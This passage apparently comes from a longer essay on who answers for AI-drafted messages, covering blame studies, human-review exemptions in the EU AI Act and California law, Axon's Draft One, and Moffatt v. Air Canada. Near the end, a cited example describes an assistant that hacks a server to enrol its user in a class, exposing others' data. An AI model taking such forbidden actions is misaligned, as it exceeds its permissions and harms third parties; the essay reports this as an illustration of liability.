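**An assistant signs as an AI.** Suppose the kettle reply ends "Ada, AI assistant". The customer knows that no employee has vouched for it, so it is more honest than a reply sent under Priya's name without her seeing it. But Ada can't take the blame. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can't be morally responsible because they can't choose to act otherwise, and the dominant view among philosophers is that such systems are not moral agents. The company chose to reply to customers this way, and it has to answer for Ada's promises as it would for Priya's. The label gives the customer some reason to question a surprising promise, but the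 company is in a much better position to know its returns policy.

**A tool hides a changed recipient.** The reviewer approves a reply to the kettle customer, and the tool sends it to someone else while still displaying the customer's address. The reviewer could neither control where it went nor find out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a driver who crashes because somebody tampered with the brakes or drugged his tea, and who is therefore not responsible. Here the blame probably belongs to the provider, or to the company if it had already heard of misdirected replies and kept using the tool. If nobody could reasonably have known about the fault, nobody is to blame, but the company still owes an explanation to the customer whose details it disclosed. The verdict on the reviewer would change if the screen had shown the new address and she had overlooked it.

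### Whom people actually blame

Customers and colleagues rarely check whether these conditions are met before they blame somebody. How people assign blame in experiments is a separate question from how they should assign it.

People care what someone knew when they are told about it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 Americans read about a man, a company or a robot using a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater, either knowing about the pollution or not. This knowledge had by far the largest effect on how wrong participants thought the action was, and the kind of user made no significant difference overall. But participants knew what the user knew, whereas a customer who receives an incorrect email doesn't know how long the reviewer had to check it.

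People also tend to blame whoever carried out the act. In one scenario in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks. Participants gave the person an average blame rating of 94 and the AI 25. When the AI did the hacking, they blamed the AI more. An approval step makes a person the sender of the message, so people will probably blame her more, even if she could check very little.

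AI can also draw blame away from people. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, paired students with a stranger in a messaging app to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger worked for the researchers and followed a script, either cooperating or refusing to agree. Some pairs used an app that offered AI-written smart replies. Afterwards, each student divided responsibility for the outcome in shares totaling 100%. When the talks failed, students gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility in the ordinary app but only 64% in the app with smart replies. They assigned the difference to the AI, and their own share hardly changed.

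Students were wrong to partly excuse the partner for the messages, because the partner never used a smart reply. Requiring the shares to add up to 100% may also have exaggerated the effect, since any share given to the AI had to be taken from someone else, whereas two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm. The study covered only 98 conversations, most of them with young women at one university.

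When the talks succeeded, the AI received no significant share of the responsibility, so students blamed it for failure without crediting it for success. Philosophers have described a different asymmetry in what people who use AI deserve. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that someone who uses generative AI may deserve little credit for a good text, because it took little skill or effort, and still deserve full blame for a harmful one, because carelessness is enough for blame. By this argument, a reviewer deserves little credit for the 196 drafts that were fine, but if she had time to check, she can fairly be blamed for the other four.

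### When readers learn that AI helped

Recipients also judge the sender's character. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, ran two experiments with 399 people, who read a message from an imaginary friend called John after a neighbourhood event. Some saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it. The table shows how warm John seemed in the larger experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

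| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the reader | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apologises | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boasts | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blames the reader | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, so kind messages earn less praise and unkind ones do less damage. The evidence is strong for kind messages. For boasts and blame, the small rises in warmth could easily be chance, so the experiment shows only that the label didn't make John look worse. The experiment measured warmth, not responsibility for a mistake, but it supports the inbox rule that an employee writes personal apologies.

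University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey in which Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman asked 1,100 professionals about a congratulatory message written with different amounts of AI help. When a supervisor had used little help, 83% thought the supervisor was sincere. When the supervisor had used a lot, 40% to 52% thought so, and fewer people found the message professional. The respondents were more lenient about their own use of AI. That double standard is hard to defend, because if heavy AI use makes a manager's congratulations insincere, it does the same to an employee's.

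People's stated views on AI also differ from their reactions to particular emails. Liu and colleagues' ten interviewees overwhelmingly rejected AI for very personal messages, and some called the content "fake" and its sender a "traitor". But in a survey by the same researchers, people trusted the writers of personal emails, such as a note about a dead pet, more than the writers of practical ones, even when they believed that AI had written the emails.

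In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the diversity office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the importance of looking after one another. A line at the bottom said that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students were angry, an associate dean apologised for "poor judgment", and two administrators stepped back from their work in the office while the college investigated.

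The smart replies in Hohenstein and Jung's experiment shielded the human partner from blame, but at Vanderbilt nobody blamed ChatGPT. Unlike the clerk with 300 drafts, the administrators could read every word, had time to think, and could have written the email themselves, so they were fully responsible for sending it.

The administrators' email implied, as a condolence note does, that somebody had thought about its readers, but they had handed much of that work to a tool. That was their mistake, and it had little to do with accuracy. The criticism was fair, but they faced it because they had disclosed using the tool. If they had deleted the disclosure in the last line, most readers would probably never have known and nobody would have complained, but the students would have received the same email and been misled about who wrote it.

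## Proving that a person reviewed the message

Vanderbilt's administrators chose to disclose that ChatGPT had helped with their email. Some laws now require such a disclosure, and several of them waive that or other duties once a person has reviewed the message. A company that relies on one of these exemptions may have to show that the review happened.

### Laws that lift a duty after human review

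Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires the "deployer", roughly the organisation operating the AI tool, to disclose that AI generated or altered text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and "a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

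The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require that review to be a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone who knows the subject, including a check of the facts. Correcting the grammar, checking with other software or giving cursory approval doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exemption lapses. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

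Article 50(4) doesn't cover the kettle reply, because the Commission doesn't treat private correspondence as published. It would cover a page on the company's website warning that a kettle can give electric shocks, since consumer safety is a matter of public interest.

Article 50(1) matters more for an inbox. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission exempts tools that help customer-service staff write to customers, but warns that "the mere possibility for humans to intervene" doesn't remove the duty. Where a service mixes AI and human answers, the AI's answers need a disclosure unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans". If the 200-draft inbox served customers in the EU, the 120 parcel updates that the agent sends alone would need a disclosure, but the 75 drafts held for the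 reviewer would not, as long as she properly reviews them. Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for, so a buyer in Usman's position in the EU should learn that an AI agent is answering for the seller.

California's AB 3030 applies the same idea to medicine. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, it covers clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write "patient communications pertaining to patient clinical information". Each message must include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human. Under the statute, reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 1339.75*, neither is required if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills, as Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect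 Providers* (2024) explains, and the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break it. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* lists the law as in force.

AB 3030 doesn't define "reviewed". In Biro's simulation, a doctor who read and sent the draft that mistook diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug would probably have met the statute's wording, so the child's parents would have received no disclaimer. The law firm Sheppard Mullin advises clinics to make sure review doesn't become "a rubber stamp of approval", and mentions a concern that the exemption could give patients a "false sense of security".

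Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, matters when a message carries a decision. Since 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a $40 refund is almost certainly too minor to count, but the law's preamble gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that does. A company can make such decisions automatically in some cases, for instance with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand that a human step in, and can contest the result.

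Those rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank clerk approves each refusal that the software drafts, the bank can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, so the applicant has no rights under Article 22. European data protection authorities anticipated this argument. Their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require meaningful oversight, rather than a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a drafted refusal that clerks nearly always approve might count as the decision even before a clerk approves it.

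### Why companies will supply clicks

These laws reward review by exempting companies from a duty they would rather avoid. AI labels, for example, reduce goodwill, as Khadpe's and Liu's experiments showed.

Suppose the kettle company built its own drafting tool and has customers in the EU. Reviewing the 75 held drafts carefully costs $75 a day, while approving them unread, at five seconds each, costs about $3. Skipping the review saves about $18,000 a year, and in both cases the log shows 75 approvals with a name and a time. The company could save the same money honestly by labelling the replies as AI-written, but it would lose some of its customers' trust. Unread approval saves the money without the label, so companies will choose it unless somebody can tell it from a real review.

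They needn't intend to deceive anyone. A manager who gradually raises the number of drafts per hour gets the same result, and may believe that the reviews are real.

Regulators can refuse to accept clicks and demand evidence, but this works only if checking is easy. The Commission's guidelines already rule out cursory approval. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of $5 million therefore risks at most $150,000. If clicking saves it $18,000 a year, it saves more than it risks on average unless the chance of the maximum fine is above 12% a year. Authorities with thousands of companies to watch are unlikely to catch and fine one offender in eight every year.

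The EU has not made it very easy to prove that a person reviewed a message. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks signatories for a review policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. The policy "does not entail having to document individual instances" of review. An earlier draft had stricter minimum requirements, including the date of approval and a reference to the final version, according to *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026), a joint submission from the Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions.

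Dropping those two items spared newsrooms some paperwork and probably lost little evidence, because any approval button can produce a date and a file reference, but nothing better replaced them. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have since judged the code adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Some national authorities may still expect more. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, for example, includes "the traceability of these interventions" among the signs of genuine human oversight.

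Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring a label whether or not anyone reviewed the text. But a clerk who checked every fact and rewrote half the reply would then have to use the same label as one who read nothing, and readers soon stop noticing a label that appears on everything. The exemption for reviewed text gives companies a reason to review messages properly, but only if a record can show whether they did.

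### What each part of a record shows

A useful record has to let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the tool wrote, what the person did and what went out.

| Item | What it helps to show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | What the tool wrote | Whether anybody read it |
| Final text, recipients and attachments | What the company sent | Which parts a person wrote, unless the first draft survives |
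| Edits, with times | Which words the reviewer changed | Whether she checked the words she left alone |
| Approver | Whose account approved the message | Who was at the keyboard, or whether she knew the subject |
| Times of opening and approval | That she was too quick to have read it | That she was reading during a long gap |
| Other records she opened | That the purchase date was on her screen | That she compared it with the returns rule |
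| Versions of the model, its instructions and the company's rules | Why the draft was wrong, and which other drafts share the fault | Anything about the review |

Timestamps alone can show that a reviewer didn't read a message, but not that she did, so the other log entries matter more. Suppose she opened the kettle reply at 10:14:02 and the order at 10:14:40, changed the refund to a free repair at 10:15:30 and sent the reply at 10:16:10. That is strong evidence of a real review. If she had opened the order and then approved the draft unchanged, she might have checked it carefully and agreed with it, or she might never have compared the dates.

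When the AI drafts well, most messages need no changes, so a single unedited approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the message. Evidence of real review has to come from many messages together, above all from tests with planted errors. If the reviewer caught 30 of the last 50 planted errors, a regulator can learn more from that result than from a year of timestamps.

Recording the versions helps the company trace mistakes. Suppose it cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 on Monday, and on Tuesday the tool was still reading the old policy page. Without the policy version in the record, the kettle refund would look like a random mistake by the model. The version shows that the tool correctly applied an outdated rule, so the company knows to check every other refund reply since Monday.

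The program that releases messages should write the review record, since the drafting tool could get its own history wrong. The company also has an interest in what its records show, so each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every later code, and will still be caught if the company sends the latest code to an outside auditor every day. The codes help detect later tampering, but they can't show whether a reviewer read the message before clicking.

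### Draft One and the missing drafts

AI-generated text in a police report can send somebody to prison. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio but not its video. The officer then corrects the draft, adds what the audio missed and submits the report.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes several safeguards against careless approval. The draft contains bracketed gaps, and the software won't accept a report that still has one. Before submitting, the officer types their name under a statement that they reviewed the report in detail and are "willing to testify to the accuracy of this report". Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents with an arrest, but a department can turn it on for both.

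A department can also have the software insert obvious errors, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. In one of Axon's examples, a spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". This stops an officer who reads nothing, but one who skims the page will notice an error like this and may still miss that the report puts the knife in the wrong person's hand. The exercise also doesn't measure how many mistakes officers miss, because the software blocks the report until the inserted errors are gone.

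A department can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, or only warn them if they haven't. Moving words around counts as a change. At the 10% setting, an officer with a 400-word draft could meet the requirement by moving a 40-word sentence, and an officer with an accurate draft would have to alter it anyway. The signature rule also has a gap, because officers who paste the text into another system can copy up to half of it, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks them to sign.

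The audit log is better at catching officers who change an answer to get around the software's restrictions. It records the type of incident the officer selected, so if the software refuses to draft a report because there was an arrest and the officer then changes the answer, a supervisor can see it.

Axon's Draft One kept none of the drafts for its first customers. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's own material. It reported that an Axon product manager had told a panel that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers using a word processor don't have to save every draft either.

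EFF's answer to that comparison is convincing. Unlike a report typed in a word processor, a Draft One report mixes the officer's text with the model's, and without the original draft nobody can tell which is which. A threatening gesture described in the report may be something the officer saw or something the model inferred from the audio. An officer accused of lying could blame the software. EFF wants police to stop using such tools altogether, but its main finding rests on Axon's own account. EFF also found that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

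A label on AI-assisted reports can help auditors as well as readers. Some departments could not say which reports AI had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "draft one".

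California's legislature took up the problem in SB 524, which the California Public Defenders Association sponsored and two police associations opposed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user because the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. The committee also cites the only randomised trial of AI-written police reports, which found no measurable saving in officers' time. If careful review uses up the time that AI drafting saves, a department that bought the tool to save time has a reason to accept less careful review.

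The governor signed SB 524 on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), an agency's policy must require any report written wholly or partly with AI to name the program and state prominently that AI was used. The officer must sign to verify "that they reviewed the contents of that report" and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

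Under SB 524, unlike AB 3030 and Article 50(4), the officer's review doesn't remove the label. An officer who signs without reading therefore still has to disclose the use of AI, and the saved draft may later expose the lack of review. Lawyers can compare the draft with the final report and ask the officer in court why a sentence changed, or why a false one didn't. This doesn't guarantee a careful review, but it exposes a careless officer to a risk that a careless inbox reviewer doesn't face.

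Axon has added a setting that keeps original drafts, but it is off by default, so each California department has to turn it on. It saves the text as it stood before the officer began editing, but no versions between that and the final report. A second setting deletes drafts when the department deletes the footage, which could breach SB 524 if the department keeps the report longer than the video. Axon advises departments that must keep reports longer to leave this setting off. If a department redacts a report while sealing part of a case, the software deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has downloaded it. EFF called SB 524 "a good first step". Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, chose a simpler rule and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI's help.

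### Sixty-three documents and one way to object

A report written with Draft One is at least signed and can be challenged in court. Messages that agents send by themselves are often neither signed nor open to such a challenge. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers as well as technical guides, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document clearly described what is needed to hold somebody accountable for an agent's action.

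| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| A trace of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for a person to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

The standards were strict. An agent that just retried after failing didn't count as repairing the failure, and a feedback form counted as a clear way to challenge an action only if it was backed by a documented review. The only clear example of a way to challenge an action came from work on AI design in general and didn't describe an agent. Yet 30 of the documents clearly discussed effects on people other than the user.

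The audit can't show how often real products lack these controls, because companies may have some that they don't publish. One person coded the documents, which Shi and DiFranzo chose for their detail about how agents run. Many were research papers with other aims. Even so, such detailed documents would be the most likely to describe a way to object, and almost none did.

A trace is useful mainly to people who can open it. Meta's logs helped Robb discover that he had chosen "Allow Always", but Usman had no access to them. Even a complete message log can omit facts needed to settle a dispute, such as which instruction authorised the recipient or who can withdraw the message.

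### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping more records to prove that a person reviewed each message creates its own risks. At 200 drafts a day, the inbox would store 50,000 drafts in a working year, about 1,000 of them seriously wrong. Some would contain another customer's address, and others would make accusations that the reviewer rightly deleted. A draft that falsely calls a patient a drug user can do harm if it leaks or if a colleague mistakes it for the final version. SB 524 addresses a small part of this problem by providing that a draft isn't the officer's statement.

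Drafts that a department keeps as evidence may also be used to develop the AI tool that wrote them. Axon's *Detailed description of use case Draft One customized rules* explains how the company compares drafts with final reports to find the edits that an agency's officers make repeatedly, and turns them into rules for the tool. Axon instructs the model that does this to leave out personal information, then merges the results from many reports. The purpose is reasonable, and SB 524 lets vendors use the data to improve accuracy.

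Proving that a reviewer read a draft also burdens her. The log has to record when she opened the draft, what else she looked at and how long she took, which amounts to watching her all day. Shi and DiFranzo cite research showing that keeping records for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and meet resistance from staff. They recommend limiting what the records are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and giving different people different views of the same record.

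For the inbox, the company could keep the full record of a parcel update for a month, and the full record of a refund reply until the time for disputing it has passed. Once those periods end, it could delete the text and keep only a short code computed from it. If a customer later produces the original email, the company can compute the code again and confirm that it sent those exact words. The text can't be recovered from the code, so a leak of old codes would reveal very little about anyone. The company could store the timings separately, use them to test the review step, and open one person's timings only after a specific complaint. Police departments can't delete the text in this way, because a defence lawyer needs the draft itself.

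### What the recipient should be able to get

Few of these records help the customer unless she can ask for something. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authorities, but the authorities may fine the company without the customer getting her $40. California already requires state agencies to explain how to reach a human employee when they use generative AI to write to people about services and benefits.

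AB 3030 also requires clinics to include instructions for reaching a person, but not if a clinician has reviewed the message. That exemption seems a mistake, because the patient needs a way to reach a person just as much if the clinician missed something, and the instructions take up one line. Patients can often reply to the message, but the reply may go back to the same tool.

A customer who disputes a message should be able to learn whether a person approved it before it went out, and which facts and rule the company relied on. She also needs a reference number that staff can use to find the record. Someone who didn't approve the original and has the power to change it should give her a new decision, with reasons. She doesn't need the reviewer's timings or the full log, which may contain other people's details.

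Whether the person affected by a message should also see its first draft depends on how seriously the message can affect them. A defendant needs the first draft of a police report because the report may decide whether they go to prison. A patient harmed after a wrong reply also has a good claim to see it. The draft would add almost nothing in a dispute about a kettle's purchase date.

If the company had refused the refund, it could have told her most of this in four sentences at the end of its email: "AI drafted this reply and an employee checked it. You bought the kettle 40 days ago, and we accept returns for 30 days. If you think we have this wrong, reply with the reference 4471. A different employee will look at your case and answer within two working days."

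## Who is legally liable for a wrong message

Suppose the company had promised the kettle customer her $40 by mistake and now refuses to pay. If she sues, a court has to decide whether the promise counts as the company's and whether it is binding. The law differs between countries, and one email can raise questions of contract, negligence, consumer protection and data protection.

In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, a promise usually isn't enforceable unless the other side gives something in return. If the reply says "Post the kettle back and we'll refund you", the customer gives something by posting it, and then has a good claim to the $40. Until then the company can usually withdraw the offer, which is another reason to send a correction quickly. If she has already bought a replacement because of the promise, a US court may still enforce it if her reliance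 was reasonable.

### The tool's promise belongs to its user

The American rules on promises made by software are older than language models. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, such a program can make a contract with a person or with another such program. The Massachusetts General Court's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows contracts between two programs "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

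A contract normally requires both sides to intend it, and software has no intentions. According to the drafters' comments on the act, the intention comes from how people program and use the machine. For example, if a computer orders goods whenever stock runs low, the order is treated as an act of the computer's owner.

The term "electronic agent" is a little misleading. In ordinary law, an agent is a person with authority to act for somebody else, and an employer can sometimes escape a deal by showing that a clerk had no authority to make it. The 1999 act treats software as a tool, so lack of authority is a weaker excuse for a program's promise than for a clerk's. The company is responsible for the 120 parcel updates that its agent sends without review, just as it is for the replies that its reviewer approves.

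The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree in advance who an automated message is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's accompanying guide (2025) lists facts that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For messages sent from the company's inbox, all three point to the company.

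They point less neatly to Robb, who deployed Muse and would have received the money for the keyboard, while Meta controlled much of how the agent behaved. But the article concerns the two parties to a deal, here Robb and Usman. If Usman had insisted on buying at the price Muse accepted, Robb would have complained that he misunderstood a permission setting, which Usman had never seen. A rule like article 7 would almost certainly have attributed the acceptance to Robb. UNCITRAL left claims like Robb's against Meta to other law.

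Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle some of these liability questions by contract, but consumers don't negotiate such clauses. The European Law Institute is working on standard clauses for businesses, and a working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), came out in May.

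### Whose mistakes the law will undo

Section 10 of the American act gives people a narrow right to undo a mistake they make while dealing with someone else's software. Suppose the customer wants two kettles but types 20, and the company's agent accepts the order without showing her a summary. She can cancel if she tells the company promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the kettles, and hasn't used them or otherwise benefited. The company can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. But the right applies only if the software gave her no chance to catch the error, so the company can avoid such cancellations by showing her the order and asking her to confirm it.

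The drafters' comments limit the right to human error and leave a program's errors mostly to the ordinary law of mistake. The right therefore doesn't help a company whose own tool wrongly promises a refund.

That limit has an odd effect now that customers have agents too. A customer who means to order two and types 20 may be able to cancel, but if her own agent makes that mistake when ordering from the company's agent, she probably loses the protection. The drafters in 1999 were thinking of a person at a keyboard dealing with a company's automated system.

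The ordinary law of mistake may still release a company from an absurd promise, usually where the other side had reason to know that something was wrong. UNCITRAL wrote a version of this idea into article 8 of its model law, an optional article for countries that want a specific rule. A party can't rely on an automated action if both of these hold:

- the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action;
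- the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

The $40 refund fails both conditions. One in ten of the company's refund drafts is wrong, so the company can reasonably expect some mistaken refunds, and the customer had no reason to doubt a polite email about an ordinary sum. If the tool had promised $4,000 for the same kettle, the company would have a good case on both conditions.

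Avoiding tests with planted errors wouldn't help a company much. The results could be used against it as proof that it knew mistakes were getting out, but the condition depends on what the company could reasonably have expected, so a company that never measured its error rate is in much the same position as one that did.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a wrong automated message is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there told Moffatt that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow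 applications after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on November 17. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

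Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it caused a financial loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this argument implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". Many retellings, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute that phrase to the airline. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people.

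Air Canada also argued that the customer could have reached the right answer with one click. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website over another, or compare the two. That reasoning would help the kettle customer if the company pointed to the 30-day rule on its returns page.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The damages seem to be $10 too low, because the two fares in the decision add up to $1,640.36 but the tribunal used $1,630.36.

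The Air Canada ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts may find it persuasive but needn't follow it. Air Canada also argued its case badly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce and giving no information about how the chatbot worked. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a clear notice, such as "An employee must confirm any refund", would protect a company. Such a notice would probably make it less reasonable to rely on the message, but putting it under every email would make the company's customer service much less useful.

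Carelessness was also part of the claim, and the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. A company that could prove it had checked its drafts properly might defeat a negligence claim even if one error got through. This wouldn't help if the customer had a contract, because a company has to keep a contract however careful it was.

### Laws against blaming the AI

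Some legislatures have ruled out the argument that the software acted by itself. Utah did so early, in the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), and moved the rule to a new chapter a year later. Under that chapter, the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), amended in 2026, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement" or carried out the act.

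Utah defines generative AI, for this purpose, as a system that works "with limited or no human oversight". A draft that an employee properly reviews might fall outside this definition, but the business would gain nothing, because it would then have to defend a false statement its own employee approved.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) reaches further. It applies to civil claims generally and to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, including providers and the companies that use their tools. None of them may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes it as narrow but targeted.

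The law only stops defendants from blaming the AI itself, which can't pay damages. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and they can argue that someone else shares the fault. Suppose a drafting tool sends a customer's address to a stranger, and the customer sues the company. The company can't defend itself by saying the tool acted on its own, but it can argue that the provider shipped a faulty update. The provider can't blame the tool either, but it can respond that the company ignored a warning.

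Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

### Professionals who sign

An employer is generally liable for what its employees do in their jobs, so the kettle customer would sue the company, not the reviewer. Lawyers and doctors are different because their professional duties apply to them personally.

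The American Bar Association applied this to lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory because each state makes its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool well enough to know its limits, and how much they have to check depends on the tool and the task. They must verify the AI's legal analysis and citations before filing anything in court. They also need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what people type, and a standard clause in the client's contract isn't enough. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for the time they spend checking a draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Because the client pays for the checking, these lawyers have a better incentive to do it carefully than the inbox reviewer has.

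The High Court in London dealt with two cases involving invented citations in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one case, a barrister's papers in a housing dispute cited five court decisions that didn't exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 decisions cited in a claim for about £89 million were invented. The client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor hadn't checked it.

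The judges held that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. They referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. They also found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but chose not to start them. She had denied using AI, but the judges thought she had either used it or deliberately included false citations. A judge had earlier ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

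The court also told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managers of law firms that publishing guidance wasn't enough and that they had to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it. Applied to other workplaces, this would put a duty on the tool operator as well as on the person who signs.

A lawyer can check whether a case exists in about a minute using a legal database, so one who doesn't has very little excuse. A doctor's liability is harder to judge. Most of the doctors in Biro's simulation missed each error, so a doctor sued for negligence over the child with diabetic ketoacidosis might argue that most competent colleagues would have missed the error too. That argument could easily fail, because courts judge doctors by what a competent doctor should do. If it succeeded, the parents would have a stronger claim against the hospital for choosing a way of working that leads most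 doctors to miss such errors.

### What the provider owes

Providers commonly tell users in their terms to check the output before relying on it, and limit their own liability, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. If the kettle company pays $200 a month for its drafting tool, it could recover at most $2,400 under such a limit. If a leak of medical details cost it $200,000, it would bear almost 99% of the loss.

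These terms bind only the people who agreed to them. A customer whose address leaked never signed anything with the provider, so she can sue it for negligence if she can show that it owed her a duty of care, breached that duty, and caused her loss. The Business Times explains why negligence is hard to prove when an agent can take many kinds of action. In its example, an assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, finds the server down for maintenance, and hacks it to get the user's data, exposing other people's information. The model's builder has never heard of the company that runs the server, and there may be several other businesses between them, each controlling only part of what happened.

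An inbox tool is a simpler case because its provider knows that customers will read the messages and can easily predict wrong refunds. But the loss is purely financial, and courts in common-law countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for such losses unless the two sides had some close relationship, as Air Canada had with its passenger. The kettle customer has that kind of relationship with the company, but not with the firm that built the company's model.

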